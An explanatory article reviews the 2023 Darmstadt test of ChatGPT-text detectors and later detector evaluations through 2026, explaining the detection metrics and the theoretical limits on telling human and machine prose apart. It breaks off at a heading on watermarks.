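# The 2023 test of ChatGPT detectors by Pegoraro and colleagues, and whether AI-written text can be detected

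## What did the 2023 study test, and what did it find?

In April 2023 four computer scientists at the Technical University of Darmstadt released a test of programs meant to recognise text from ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had launched the previous November. Such programs were in demand because students were handing in essays written by ChatGPT, and the programming site Stack Overflow had temporarily banned its answers. In *To ChatGPT, or not to ChatGPT*, Pegoraro, Kumari and colleagues (2023) ran 20 of these tools on a mixture of human and ChatGPT answers. The best tool flagged only 47.3% of the ChatGPT answers.

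The paper by Pegoraro and colleagues seems never to have gone beyond a preprint. dblp, a bibliography of computer science, lists no journal or conference version. *DEMASQ* (Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that the same four people later built and presented at NDSS 2024, a peer-reviewed security conference. Their slides for that talk (Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024) still cite the preprint for the older tools' scores. Reviewers therefore saw most of the preprint's figures, which *DEMASQ* reprints, but only as background to different work.

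### How a detector reaches a verdict

A detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text as machine-written. Raising the threshold means fewer human writers are wrongly flagged, but the detector misses more machine-written text.

Two rates measure a detector's accuracy at a given threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine-written texts that it flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Pegoraro and colleagues report the second as a true-negative rate (TNR), which is 100% minus the FPR. Given 1,000 ChatGPT answers and 1,000 human ones, a tool with a TPR of 47.3% and a TNR of 98.0% would flag 473 of the ChatGPT answers and 20 of the human ones.

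Neither rate means much without the other. A program that flags every tenth text, regardless of content, would have a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 10%. Its TNR would therefore be 90%, even though it can't tell AI-written text from human writing. The gap between TPR and FPR is a better measure of skill because it is zero for any program that guesses.

Many detectors of the time got their score from perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to each token given what came before. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token:

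PPL = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

Suppose a model gives the tokens in a four-token phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The natural logarithms are about −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39, which average −1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8. A more unusual phrase might get 0.1, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.02, which gives an average logarithm of −3.11 and a perplexity of about 22. The model's uncertainty at each step is roughly that of a choice among three equally likely tokens for the first phrase and 22 for the second.

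Language models tend to choose probable words, so their output tends to have low perplexity. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) checked this for ChatGPT in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, measuring perplexity with the small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. ChatGPT's answers clustered at low values, while human answers spread over a wide range with a long tail of high values. The two groups overlapped, and a perplexity detector cannot tell a machine from a person who writes predictable prose. No detector could identify the writer of a completely predictable text. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) gives the example of a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it.

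The other main kind of detector is the trained classifier, which learns from labelled examples of human and machine text. OpenAI's detector, released in January 2023, was one. OpenAI collected pairs of texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by a model, and adjusted a language model to tell them apart. To keep false positives low, the company set the public version to flag a text only when its confidence was very high. This partly explains the detector's low TPR.

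Trained classifiers do best on text that resembles their training examples. OpenAI warned that its classifier was sometimes extremely confident in a wrong prediction when a text differed greatly from its training data. CheckGPT, a classifier for the abstracts of academic papers, was 98% to 99% accurate according to its developers. But when Kumari and colleagues ran its three versions on answers to general questions, they flagged between 2.1% and 13.3% of ChatGPT's text.

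Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced DetectGPT, which needs no training examples. It makes many small rewrites of a passage and compares the probability that the suspected source model assigns to the original with the average for the rewrites. If the rewrites are clearly less probable, the passage probably came from that model, because a model's own output tends to sit near a local peak of its probability function, while human text does not.

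### The questions and the answers

The Darmstadt team took its questions from HC3, a corpus that Guo and colleagues published in January 2023. The English part has 24,322 questions, with 58,546 human answers and 26,903 from ChatGPT. It covers medicine, finance, computer science and general knowledge, but unevenly. About 17,000 of the questions and 51,336 of the human answers come from a Reddit forum where users explain things as if to a five-year-old, so the human text in this test is mostly informal web comments. The corpus does not draw on student essays, the texts that teachers most wanted to check.

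Pegoraro and colleagues kept all 58,546 human answers from HC3 and started with 72,966 answers from ChatGPT, exactly three times the number of questions. Kumari and colleagues describe asking gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, for three answers to each question, so most or all of the ChatGPT answers were new rather than taken from HC3.

They then cut the collection to about a tenth of its size, or some 13,000 texts, by measuring how similar the human and ChatGPT answers were to each other and keeping those with the highest and lowest similarity. They presumably wanted to include both hard and easy cases. But this left out the answers of middling similarity, so a TPR measured on this set may not hold for ordinary ChatGPT answers. It is also unclear whether the selection raised or lowered the scores, because detectors mostly pick up style, and two answers can agree closely in content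 and still differ in style.

### The scores

The study's main table has 24 approaches. Four of them were research papers with no public tool to run, which leaves 20 with scores. These are some of them, with the gap between TPR and FPR added in the last column:

| Detector | TPR (%) | TNR (%) | TPR minus FPR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 classifier | 47.3 | 98.0 | 45.3 |
| ZeroGPT | 45.7 | 92.2 | 37.9 |
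| HC3 perplexity tool | 44.4 | 98.3 | 42.7 |
| Content at Scale | 38.4 | 79.8 | 18.2 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 31.9 | 91.8 | 23.7 |
| GPTZero | 27.3 | 93.5 | 20.8 |
| DetectGPT | 18.1 | 80.0 | −1.9 |
| "Hugging Face" | 10.7 | 62.9 | −26.4 |
| Originality.ai | 7.6 | 95.0 | 2.6 |
| Writer | 6.9 | 94.5 | 1.4 |

Content at Scale has the fourth-highest TPR, but it also flagged one human answer in five, so it falls behind OpenAI's classifier and GPTZero when ranked by the gap in the last column. Originality.ai and Writer flagged about 5% of human answers and only a slightly larger share of ChatGPT's, so on these texts they did little better than flagging at random. The HC3 classifier flagged ChatGPT answers about 24 times as often as human ones, which is a very different result from Writer's, even if both are called failures.

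Guo's team made two of the top three tools: the HC3 classifier and the study's perplexity entry, a demo the team published under its software name, Hello-SimpleAI (2023). The demo uses the small version of GPT-2 to compute seven perplexity figures, including the value for the whole text and the average, maximum and spread across sentences, and feeds them into a simple statistical model.

Their high TNRs may be inflated. The Darmstadt collection has exactly as many human answers as HC3, and Guo's team trained its classifiers on part of HC3. They were therefore probably trained on many of these same answers, labelled "human". This matters for a large neural network, which can memorise texts, but it matters little for the perplexity tool, which has too few inputs to do so.

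Guo and colleagues' best classifier reached an F1 score of 99.8% on held-out answers from their own corpus (F1 combines the TPR with the share of flags that are correct, and 100% is perfect), but the Darmstadt team measured a TPR of 47.3% on new ChatGPT answers to the same questions. Several differences could have contributed to the drop. Guo's team had typed its questions into ChatGPT's website and, for the Reddit questions, added the instruction to explain as if to a five-year-old. The Darmstadt answers came from a newer version of the model through a programming interface, possibly without that instruction. Kumari and colleagues also mention removing stray symbols and formatting marks from both kinds of answer, which may have removed clues that a classifier had learned to use. The selection by similarity was another difference. It is unknown which of these contributed most, but such a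 large drop on answers to the same questions suggests that the classifier had learned more about one batch of ChatGPT text than about ChatGPT text in general.

### Tools at the bottom of the table

Two tools did worse than guessing. The one listed as "Hugging Face" flagged 10.7% of ChatGPT's answers and 37.1% of the human ones. This tool was imseldrith's *ChatGPT-Detection*, a demo with one contributor and two likes. Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models and demos, did not make it. Reversing each of the tool's verdicts would have beaten guessing by 26 points, so the tool may have had a mistake in it, or the testers may have misread its output.

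DetectGPT flagged 18.1% of ChatGPT's answers and 20.0% of the human ones, probably because it needs the probabilities that the source model itself assigns to a passage. ChatGPT did not make these available, as Mitchell and colleagues pointed out, so a tester had to use another model as a stand-in. The method did far better with the right probabilities. On news articles from five models, ranging from GPT-2 to the much larger GPT-NeoX, it rated a random machine text as more likely to be machine-written than a random human one in 95% to 99% of cases. The Darmstadt score is fair evidence that DetectGPT was of little use against ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, but weak evidence against the idea behind the method.

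Other tools were old. Five of the 20 date from 2019 to 2021, and their developers designed them to detect text from earlier models such as GPT-2 or Grover, a 2019 system for generating fake news. Pegoraro and colleagues acknowledge including tools that nobody had advertised for ChatGPT. Testing them was reasonable because people were using them anyway, but their poor scores are weak evidence of what a detector designed for ChatGPT could do.

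### Short answers, missing thresholds and unknown sample sizes

The scoring rule made it harder for all the tools to score well on ChatGPT text. Kumari and colleagues, who use the same two rates, explain that a ChatGPT text counts as a miss if the tool either labels it human or does not classify it as generated. An undecided verdict on a ChatGPT answer therefore lowers the TPR, but one on a human answer does not count as a false positive, which leaves TNRs looking good. The rule is defensible, because a user who gets no verdict has not caught anything.

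OpenAI described its classifier as very unreliable below 1,000 characters. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models* puts that length at 150 to 250 words and reports that the web version would not score anything shorter. In HC3, the average human answer has about 143 words and the average ChatGPT answer about 198. Human answers to general-knowledge questions average 35. Many texts in the test must therefore have been near or below the minimum, and Pegoraro and colleagues do not explain what they did with them. They may have left them out or counted each refusal as a miss. If they counted refusals as misses, some of the 68% of ChatGPT answers that OpenAI's classifier "missed" were never scored.

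The same tool sorted texts into five categories, but a reader cannot tell which of them counted as a detection, because the paper gives no thresholds. Each row of the table shows a tool's results at only one threshold. ZeroGPT caught 45.7% of the AI-written texts while wrongly flagging 7.8% of human answers, and the perplexity tool caught 44.4% while wrongly flagging 1.7%. If the perplexity tool's threshold had been loosened until it also flagged 7.8% of human answers, it would have caught more AI-written texts, quite possibly more than ZeroGPT did and more than half. The finding that no tool caught half therefore applies only to the settings the team used.

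The paper also doesn't report the sample size for each tool or any margins of error. If every tool received the whole reduced collection, about 7,300 ChatGPT answers and 5,900 human ones, the margin on a TPR of 47.3% would be roughly one point either way, and DetectGPT's deficit of 1.9 points would be slightly larger than chance would explain. With 300 texts of each kind, the margin would be nearly six points, and chance could explain both the order of the top three and DetectGPT's deficit. The smaller sample is plausible for some rows because eight of the tools were paid services. Three answers from one model to the same question are also likely to resemble one another, which would make the true margins wider than these estimates.

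Kumari and colleagues later describe a collection of 134,178 texts, slightly larger than the original 131,512, and write that they evaluated the existing detectors on it. Their scores match the earlier ones to the decimal, which would be unlikely if the texts had changed, so the second table most likely repeats the first and should not count as a replication. They also mistakenly call the best result an "accuracy" of 47%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, and for the HC3 classifier it would be about 73% on an equal mixture of human and ChatGPT answers.

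### From the table to the abstract

In their abstract, Pegoraro and colleagues conclude that "none of the existing methods can effectively detect ChatGPT-generated content". The table supports a narrower conclusion. On this selection of short answers, at unstated thresholds, none of the 20 tools flagged half of ChatGPT's text, and most were heavily biased towards labelling text "human". This was useful to know in April 2023, especially for anyone who might have taken a "human" verdict from one of these tools as proof that a person wrote the text.

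Whether a method is "effective" depends on its use. A tool that flags 47% of machine text and 2% of human text would miss most cheating students. It could still give a usable estimate of how much of a large website came from ChatGPT, if both rates held there.

The texts contained detectable differences that the tools of early 2023 were missing. Guo and colleagues had shown single answers from their corpus to eight regular users of ChatGPT, who recognised 81% of the machine-written ones. Nine people who had never heard of ChatGPT recognised 48%. The Darmstadt team's own detector, trained on the enlarged collection, reached a TPR of 97.0% and a TNR of 96.5%. Those figures somewhat overstate its general accuracy, because nearly three quarters of the collection came from Reddit, where it made no errors. On open-domain questions its TPR was 73.9%. When Kumari and colleagues tried it on reworded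 academic abstracts from another team's dataset, which it had not seen in training, the TPR fell to between 59% and 77%, depending on how much of the abstract ChatGPT had written. Still, 97.0% is about twice the best score in the earlier table, on much the same material.

Other testers soon got very different results from some of the same detectors. Copyleaks flagged 22.9% of the ChatGPT texts in the test by Pegoraro and colleagues, but 95% of those in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* (2023), which appeared three months later.

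## Have later tests found the same?

Later tests have mostly not found the same. Other tests from 2023 gave mixed results, some as poor as those from Darmstadt. Since 2024, the better detectors have caught well over 90% of the text that ChatGPT and similar assistants write when nobody tries to disguise it. Meanwhile, many older detectors have become close to useless on text from newer models.

### Other tests from 2023

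In March 2023, shortly before the Darmstadt preprint came out, Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues began testing 14 detectors, as they report in *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text* (2023). Nine researchers each supplied six documents: one they had written in English, one they had written in another language and machine-translated, and four from ChatGPT. They left two of the ChatGPT texts unchanged, edited one by hand and ran one through a paraphrasing tool. None of the human texts had ever been online, so no detector could have been trained on them.

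Turnitin, a company whose plagiarism checker is common in universities, had the best detector, which classified 76% of the 54 documents correctly. Content at Scale came last with 33%. Weber-Wulff and colleagues concluded that the tools were "neither accurate nor reliable". But a third of the documents were ChatGPT texts reworked to hide their origin, and these lowered the scores. Six of the tools each caught 16 or 17 of the 18 unaltered ChatGPT texts, and none of the six labelled any of the nine untranslated human texts as AI-written. Nine texts are too few to establish a low false positive rate, but this result is much better than any tool achieved in the Darmstadt test. One of the six tools was built to detect GPT-2 text and had not been trained on ChatGPT's output.

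Several tools were in both tests. GPTZero caught 14 of the 18 unaltered texts (78%), compared with 27.3% in the Darmstadt test. ZeroGPT caught 15 (83%, up from 45.7%) and Writer caught eight (44%, up from 6.9%). These gaps are larger than the margin of error, which is about 20 points either way with only 18 texts. Content at Scale did worse than in Darmstadt, catching none of the texts compared with 38.4%.

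OpenAI's classifier is the only tool whose maker's own figures support the Darmstadt team's results. According to *AI Correction* (2023), an article on the news site Voicebot, OpenAI said at launch that the classifier caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. The Darmstadt team measured 31.9% and 8.2%. On 20 July 2023, less than six months after releasing it, OpenAI withdrew the classifier because of its "low rate of accuracy".

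Other small tests from that year disagreed widely. Weber-Wulff and colleagues summarise one in which seven tools were given ten AI-written passages and recognised them 27.9% of the time overall. In another, 11 tools each recognised between 56% and 88% of 75 AI-written texts, but Compilatio, which sells one of the tools, ran the test.

### Why the same tools scored so much higher in 2024

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger comparison. It uses 14,971 human documents of eight kinds, including news, recipes, poems and Reddit posts, and about 509,000 texts that 11 language models wrote with the same titles. Altered copies, such as those with misspellings or swapped letters, bring the total to over 6 million, but the figures below are for unaltered text.

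They also dealt with the problem of thresholds. For each of 12 detectors they set the threshold at the point where it flagged 5% of the human documents, and then measured how much machine text it caught. Eleven of the 12 caught more than half of ChatGPT's text. Five of the detectors were also in the Darmstadt test:

| Detector | Darmstadt test, TPR on ChatGPT text (%) | Dugan and colleagues, TPR on ChatGPT text (%) |
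|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 27.3 | 99.4 |
| Originality.ai | 7.6 | 98.2 |
| ZeroGPT | 45.7 | 93.2 |
| GLTR | 32.0 | 81.4 |
| HC3 classifier | 47.3 | 66.1 |

The order has nearly reversed. The HC3 classifier, first in Darmstadt, came ninth of 12 here, while Originality.ai went from near the bottom to nearly perfect. ZeroGPT caught more ChatGPT text than in Darmstadt, partly because it also wrongly flagged human-written text about twice as often. No threshold brought its false positive rate below 16.9%.

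Different thresholds cannot explain the results for GPTZero and Originality.ai, because their false positive rates in the Darmstadt test were 6.5% and 5.0%, close to the 5% that Dugan and colleagues allowed. A change in ChatGPT probably doesn't explain them either, since both teams used versions of gpt-3.5-turbo from the first half of 2023.

The companies probably improved their products in the meantime. Nobody can now check how much this contributed, because the early versions are no longer available. But it can't be the whole explanation, at least for GPTZero and ZeroGPT, which had already done far better in March 2023 on the texts that Weber-Wulff's group supplied.

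Longer texts may have helped too. The ChatGPT texts in the 2024 test averaged 329 tokens, or roughly 250 words, against about 200 words for ChatGPT's answers in HC3. The difference in averages is modest, but the Darmstadt collection must also have contained many very short answers. The 2024 test also had no undecided verdicts, which the Darmstadt test had counted as misses.

GLTR can help separate some of these explanations. This 2019 program measures how highly a language model ranks each word of a text among the words that could have come next. It is free to run, so later researchers could try it on HC3 itself. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) did so in *MELD* while testing their own new detector, and GLTR's AUROC was 0.995. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

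An AUROC that high puts a floor under the TPR. The AUROC is also the average TPR over all possible FPRs from 0 to 1. Let t be the TPR at an FPR of 5%. Over the first 5% of the range the TPR is at most t, and over the remaining 95% it is at most 1, so

0.995 ≤ 0.05 t + 0.95, which gives t ≥ 0.90.

With a suitable threshold, then, GLTR could catch at least about 90% of the ChatGPT answers in HC3 while flagging 5% of the human ones. In the Darmstadt test, it caught 32.0% of new ChatGPT answers to the same questions. Answer length can't explain the difference, because HC3's answers are just as short. That leaves two possible explanations. One is the threshold, which testers have to choose themselves because GLTR's makers designed the tool as a visual aid. The other is the differences between the two sets of answers that may also have hurt the HC3 classifier, such as the selection by similarity.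 Anyone with the selected Darmstadt texts could find out which mattered by running GLTR on them at several thresholds, then on the answers the team left out.

GLTR's low score seems to come mainly from how the Darmstadt team built and scored the test. That likely also explains part of the commercial tools' results, but the evidence there is indirect.

### Choosing the false-positive rate first

By 2025 Pangram, a trained classifier from Pangram Labs, had become the leading commercial detector. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared it with GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model, and trained on GPT-2's output. The two economists, who declare no financial interest, took 1,992 human passages written before 2020 from news, blogs, product reviews, restaurant reviews, novels and résumés. Four models of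 the time (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage, matched for content and length.

These are the results when a score of 0.5 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, counts as a flag. The range in the last column covers the four models:

| Detector | Human text flagged (%) | AI text missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0 | 1.3–2.7 |
| GPTZero | 0.7 | 0.3–2.9 |
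| Originality.ai | 0.1 | 2.7–37.3 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 95.0 | 0.5–1.8 |

The RoBERTa classifier missed little AI-written text because it flagged nearly everything. Its AUROC was close to 0.5, the level of chance, on most kinds of text, so changing the threshold would not have made it reliable.

Originality.ai missed 37.3% of the text from Claude Opus 4, yet its AUROC on that model's text was at least 0.984 for every genre. It ranked machine text above human text almost perfectly, but many of the machine texts scored below the 0.5 threshold. Jabarian and Imas then chose a new threshold for each genre, the one that gave the largest gap between TPR and FPR, and Originality.ai missed between 0% and 4.4% of the Opus text, depending on the genre. For novels the best threshold was 0.003. They chose these thresholds using the same passages on which they measured the errors, which makes all the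 detectors look slightly better than they are. Even so, a badly placed threshold can evidently make a good detector look poor, as may have happened in Darmstadt.

They propose that whoever uses a detector should first decide how many false accusations are tolerable, a limit they call a policy cap. A university might set it at 0.5%, or one human text in 200 wrongly flagged. It would then adjust each detector's threshold until the FPR on known human texts was at or below the cap, and compare how much AI text each detector still missed. The 2024 test used the same method, except that here the user chooses the limit based on the harm a false flag would do. Pangram was the only one of the four to meet a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy. The other two commercial tools did much better when the cap was raised to 1%.

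Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01% on false flags, but their sample is too small to test it. One false flag among 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, and even with no false flags, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15%.

Very short text had become less of a problem for detectors. On passages of under 50 words, far below the minimum for OpenAI's old classifier, Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of human-written passages in any genre, and GPTZero at most 3.3%. But GPTZero missed considerably more AI text at that length than in longer passages.

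### Results from 2026

Tests with newer models give similar results for undisguised text. The research group Epoch AI ran the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known writers, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, and 16 of those were fiction. Epoch AI also ran the detectors on 297 passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from simple instructions, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. Pangram missed none of these, GPTZero missed two and Originality.ai missed one.

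The detectors did worse when the models first read five passages by a particular author and imitated the style, which required no special tool. They missed 10% to 18% of these imitations overall, and 24% to 29% in scientific writing.

The largest recent test is *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, by Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, published in November 2026. It covers 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. The researchers tested Pangram 4.1 and general-purpose models that had not been trained specifically as detectors. They gave each model one document at a time and asked it to judge who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of the 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none as AI and Gemini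 flagged one (0.01%).

Until recently, general models were bad at recognising AI-written prose. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged the prose correctly 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% in November 2026. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, had published a similar finding in September. According to Desai and colleagues, it found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors at this task.

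Since the 24 datasets are public, the models could have seen some of the documents in training, along with the answers. Desai and colleagues checked for this in two ways. On 200 stories newer than the models' training data, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the results. They also collected 1,000 news articles published after every model in the test was released. The leading models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of these, and flagged as AI-written between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human-written. This second check is weaker because nobody knows for certain who wrote the articles, and two detectors that made the same mistakes would also agree.

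The very low FPR also has limits. The 9,687 human texts exclude everything not in English and any documents the team suspected of containing machine-written or machine-translated passages. Excluding these is sensible for getting reliable labels, but in ordinary use people run detectors on such texts too.

One of the paper's authors, Bradley Emi, works for Pangram Labs, and another works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. But the main finding hardly serves Pangram's interests, because general models matched its product, and one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, cost $27 per 1,000 documents at standard prices, compared with $376 for Pangram. Jabarian and Imas also found in their tests that Pangram's error rates on plain AI text were very low, as did Epoch AI.

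### Unfamiliar models and kinds of text

All these high scores come from up-to-date detectors tested on fairly familiar kinds of text. Detectors can fail badly outside those conditions, as some did in the 2024 test. RADAR, a free trained classifier, caught at least 96.9% of ChatGPT's book summaries, news articles, Reddit posts and encyclopedia entries, but only 0.4% of its film reviews. GPTZero caught 99.4% of ChatGPT's text but 28.9% of the text from the basic version of Mistral 7B, a small open model.

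Detectors also do worse on text from more recent models. Li and colleagues had four newer models (Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and small, fast versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT) write on the same eight kinds of subject as in the 2024 test. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts. GLTR and the HC3 classifier each caught 0.8% of the machine texts and Binoculars caught 0.6%, so all three flagged human texts at least as often as machine texts. Binoculars, which compares the perplexity figures of two language models, had caught 99.6% of ChatGPT's text in 2024, though with a threshold that flagged 5% of human texts. GLTR's AUROC fell from 0.995 on HC3 to 0.424 on the newer text, which is worse than guessing.

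MELD, the classifier that Li and colleagues built, caught 99.7% of the same texts. They also made the test, and its subjects were familiar ones. But MELD caught 98% of text from two DeepSeek models at the same FPR, although its training data included no text from that family of models. So a detector can sometimes catch text from a new model, particularly if it was trained on text from many others.

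In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) built simple classifiers from 30 measurable features of text, such as variety of vocabulary and spread of sentence lengths. One classifier reached an F1 score of 96.9% on the dataset it was trained on, which was mostly essays, news and fiction, but only 67.2% on another dataset with a broader mix of text. The most important features differed greatly between the two datasets, which suggests that the classifier had learned patterns specific to its training dataset more than general signs of machine writing.

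Classifiers trained on the broader collection did better, scoring between 78% and 83% on the essays, news and fiction. Most of them did at least as well on this text as on text from the collection they were trained on. Results on text from unfamiliar models were mixed. The best classifier trained on the narrower collection did well on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but failed on GPT-5.2. Pudasaini and colleagues did not test commercial detectors, which learn from far more data, so their figures do not contradict those for Pangram. They do show that a high score on one dataset does not guarantee a high score on another.

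Even the strongest commercial detectors miss most text from base models, which most tests leave out. A base model is a language model trained to continue text of every sort, before developers train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had base models and their assistant versions continue the same human-written openings, at about the same length. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. For GPTZero the figures were 84.5% and 2.9%. These detectors seem to respond largely to the polished style that the further training produces. This matters little for a student who pastes an essay from ChatGPT, but a "human" verdict can't rule out that a base model wrote the text.

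Thresholds do not always carry over to new material either. Li and colleagues set MELD's threshold to give an FPR of 1%, but the rate was 1.6% on a separate batch of texts and 5.5% on texts of at most 192 words. Most of the human answers in HC3 would be that short. Li and colleagues therefore recommend resetting the threshold on human writing of the kind to be checked before using the detector anywhere new.

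## Can detection be reliable in principle?

A detector's score depends on its design, its threshold and the texts in the test, so a poor score does not rule out a better detector. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues) appeared in March 2023, a month before the Darmstadt preprint, and proved a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on how much a model's text overlaps with human text.

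### A limit on every detector

Total variation distance (TV) is a number from 0 to 1 for how far apart two probability distributions are. Identical distributions have a TV of 0, and distributions with no texts in common have a TV of 1. If m(s) is the probability that the model writes a text s, and h(s) is the probability that a person does, then

TV = ½ × the sum of |m(s) − h(s)| over all possible texts

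Suppose a question had only four possible replies:

| Reply | Person's probability | Model's probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The differences add up to 0.20, so the TV is 0.10. A detector that flags only reply A has a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 40%. This 10-point gap equals the TV, and flagging any other set of replies gives no larger gap.

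The same is true of real text. At a given threshold a detector flags some set of texts. Its TPR is the probability that a machine text falls in that set, its FPR is the probability that a human text does, and the two can differ by at most the TV:

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

A ceiling on the AUROC follows, because the AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1. While the FPR is below 1 − TV, the TPR can be at most FPR + TV, and this stretch contributes at most (1 − TV²)/2 to the average. Over the rest of the range, which has length TV, the TPR can be at most 1, so this stretch contributes at most TV. Adding the two gives the theorem:

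AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595, where guessing gives 0.5. At a false positive rate of 1%, it could detect at most 11% of the machine text. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that detecting 90% at the same rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The true limit can be even lower. In the four-reply example, reply A is the best evidence that the model wrote the text, but the model is only 1.25 times as likely as a person to give it. A detector could get its FPR down to 1% by flagging reply A one time in 40, but it would then catch only 1.25% of the model's replies, far below the ceiling of 11%.

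### Do better models write more like people?

The theorem holds for any value of the TV. Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that detection will become harder because they also assume that the TV falls as models become more advanced. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues argue similarly in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* that detectors relying on the text alone will make more errors as models improve, because developers design models to produce realistic text.

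Sadasivan and colleagues offer thin evidence for the assumption. In one experiment, they trained small neural networks on three-token sequences from an artificial language, and the larger networks came closer to the original distribution. In the other, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with web text. Nobody can estimate the probability of every possible text, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. The estimated TV fell as the models got larger, but this method ignores differences between words in the same group. GPT-2 is also a base model, and the test by Anand and colleagues suggested that training a base model to be an assistant makes its prose easier to recognise.

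A detector's TPR minus its FPR can never exceed the TV, so test results put a lower limit on the TV, subject to sampling error. Pangram's 97% TPR and near-zero FPR in the November 2026 test put the TV for those texts at about 0.97 or more. Even for the imitations of particular authors in Epoch AI's test, the detectors' scores imply a TV of roughly 0.8 or more.

A low score doesn't show that human and AI texts are too similar to tell apart, because a poor detector also produces one. The largest gap among the 20 tools in the Darmstadt test was 45 points. The team's own detector later reached a gap of 93.5 points on much the same material, so the texts were different enough for a better detector to separate them. The results of GLTR and MELD differed even more on the newer texts that Li and colleagues collected.

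So for the undisguised prose of ordinary assistants, the TV was still far from zero in 2026. It is harder to tell whether it is rising or falling, because detectors have improved along with the models. These figures come from general-purpose models. A model trained specifically to write like people could have a much lower TV, and the theorem would apply to it too. Deliberate rewriting can also lower detection rates, as Sadasivan and colleagues found for all four kinds of detector they tested.

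### Many texts from one source

Even a small TV need not make detection hopeless if there is enough text. In April 2023 Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the theorem is too pessimistic for cases such as a social media account, where a tester can collect many posts. They treat the n posts as a single observation. If the posts are independent, the TV between n machine posts and n human posts approaches 1 exponentially as n grows:

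TVₙ ≈ 1 − exp(−nC)

Here C is a positive constant, called the Chernoff information, that is larger when the two distributions are easier to tell apart. The number of posts needed to reach a given AUROC grows as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single post, so a detector needs about four times as many posts if the TV is half as large.

Suppose 55% of a model's posts contain a colon, compared with 45% of human posts, and they differ in no other way. The TV for one post is 0.1. A detector that flags any account with colons in more than half its posts would do as follows:

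| Posts per account | Machine accounts flagged (%) | Human accounts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 45 |
| 100 | 82 | 13 |
| 400 | 97 | 2 |

If the shares were 52.5% and 47.5%, the detector would need 1,600 posts to do as well as it does here with 400. A detector can find some differences with far fewer posts. If 10% of a model's posts contained a phrase that no human used, the TV would again be 0.1, but 44 posts would give a 99% chance of finding the phrase at least once.

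A short essay provides much less evidence. In the theorem, a whole essay counts as one text, so there is no second sample to add. A tester could treat its sentences as samples instead. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that detection improves with length, and they also derive a version of their result for samples that are not independent. But a 500-word essay has perhaps 25 sentences, all on one topic and in one style, so each new sentence adds less information than an independent one would.

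Independence is a strong assumption even for an account. It means that every post comes separately from the same distribution, as if a different randomly chosen person wrote each human post. A real account usually belongs to one person with settled habits. Someone who uses colons in 55% of their posts would look like the machine, and collecting more posts would make the false flag more certain. An account that mixes machine-written and human posts fits neither distribution.

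### How a watermark works

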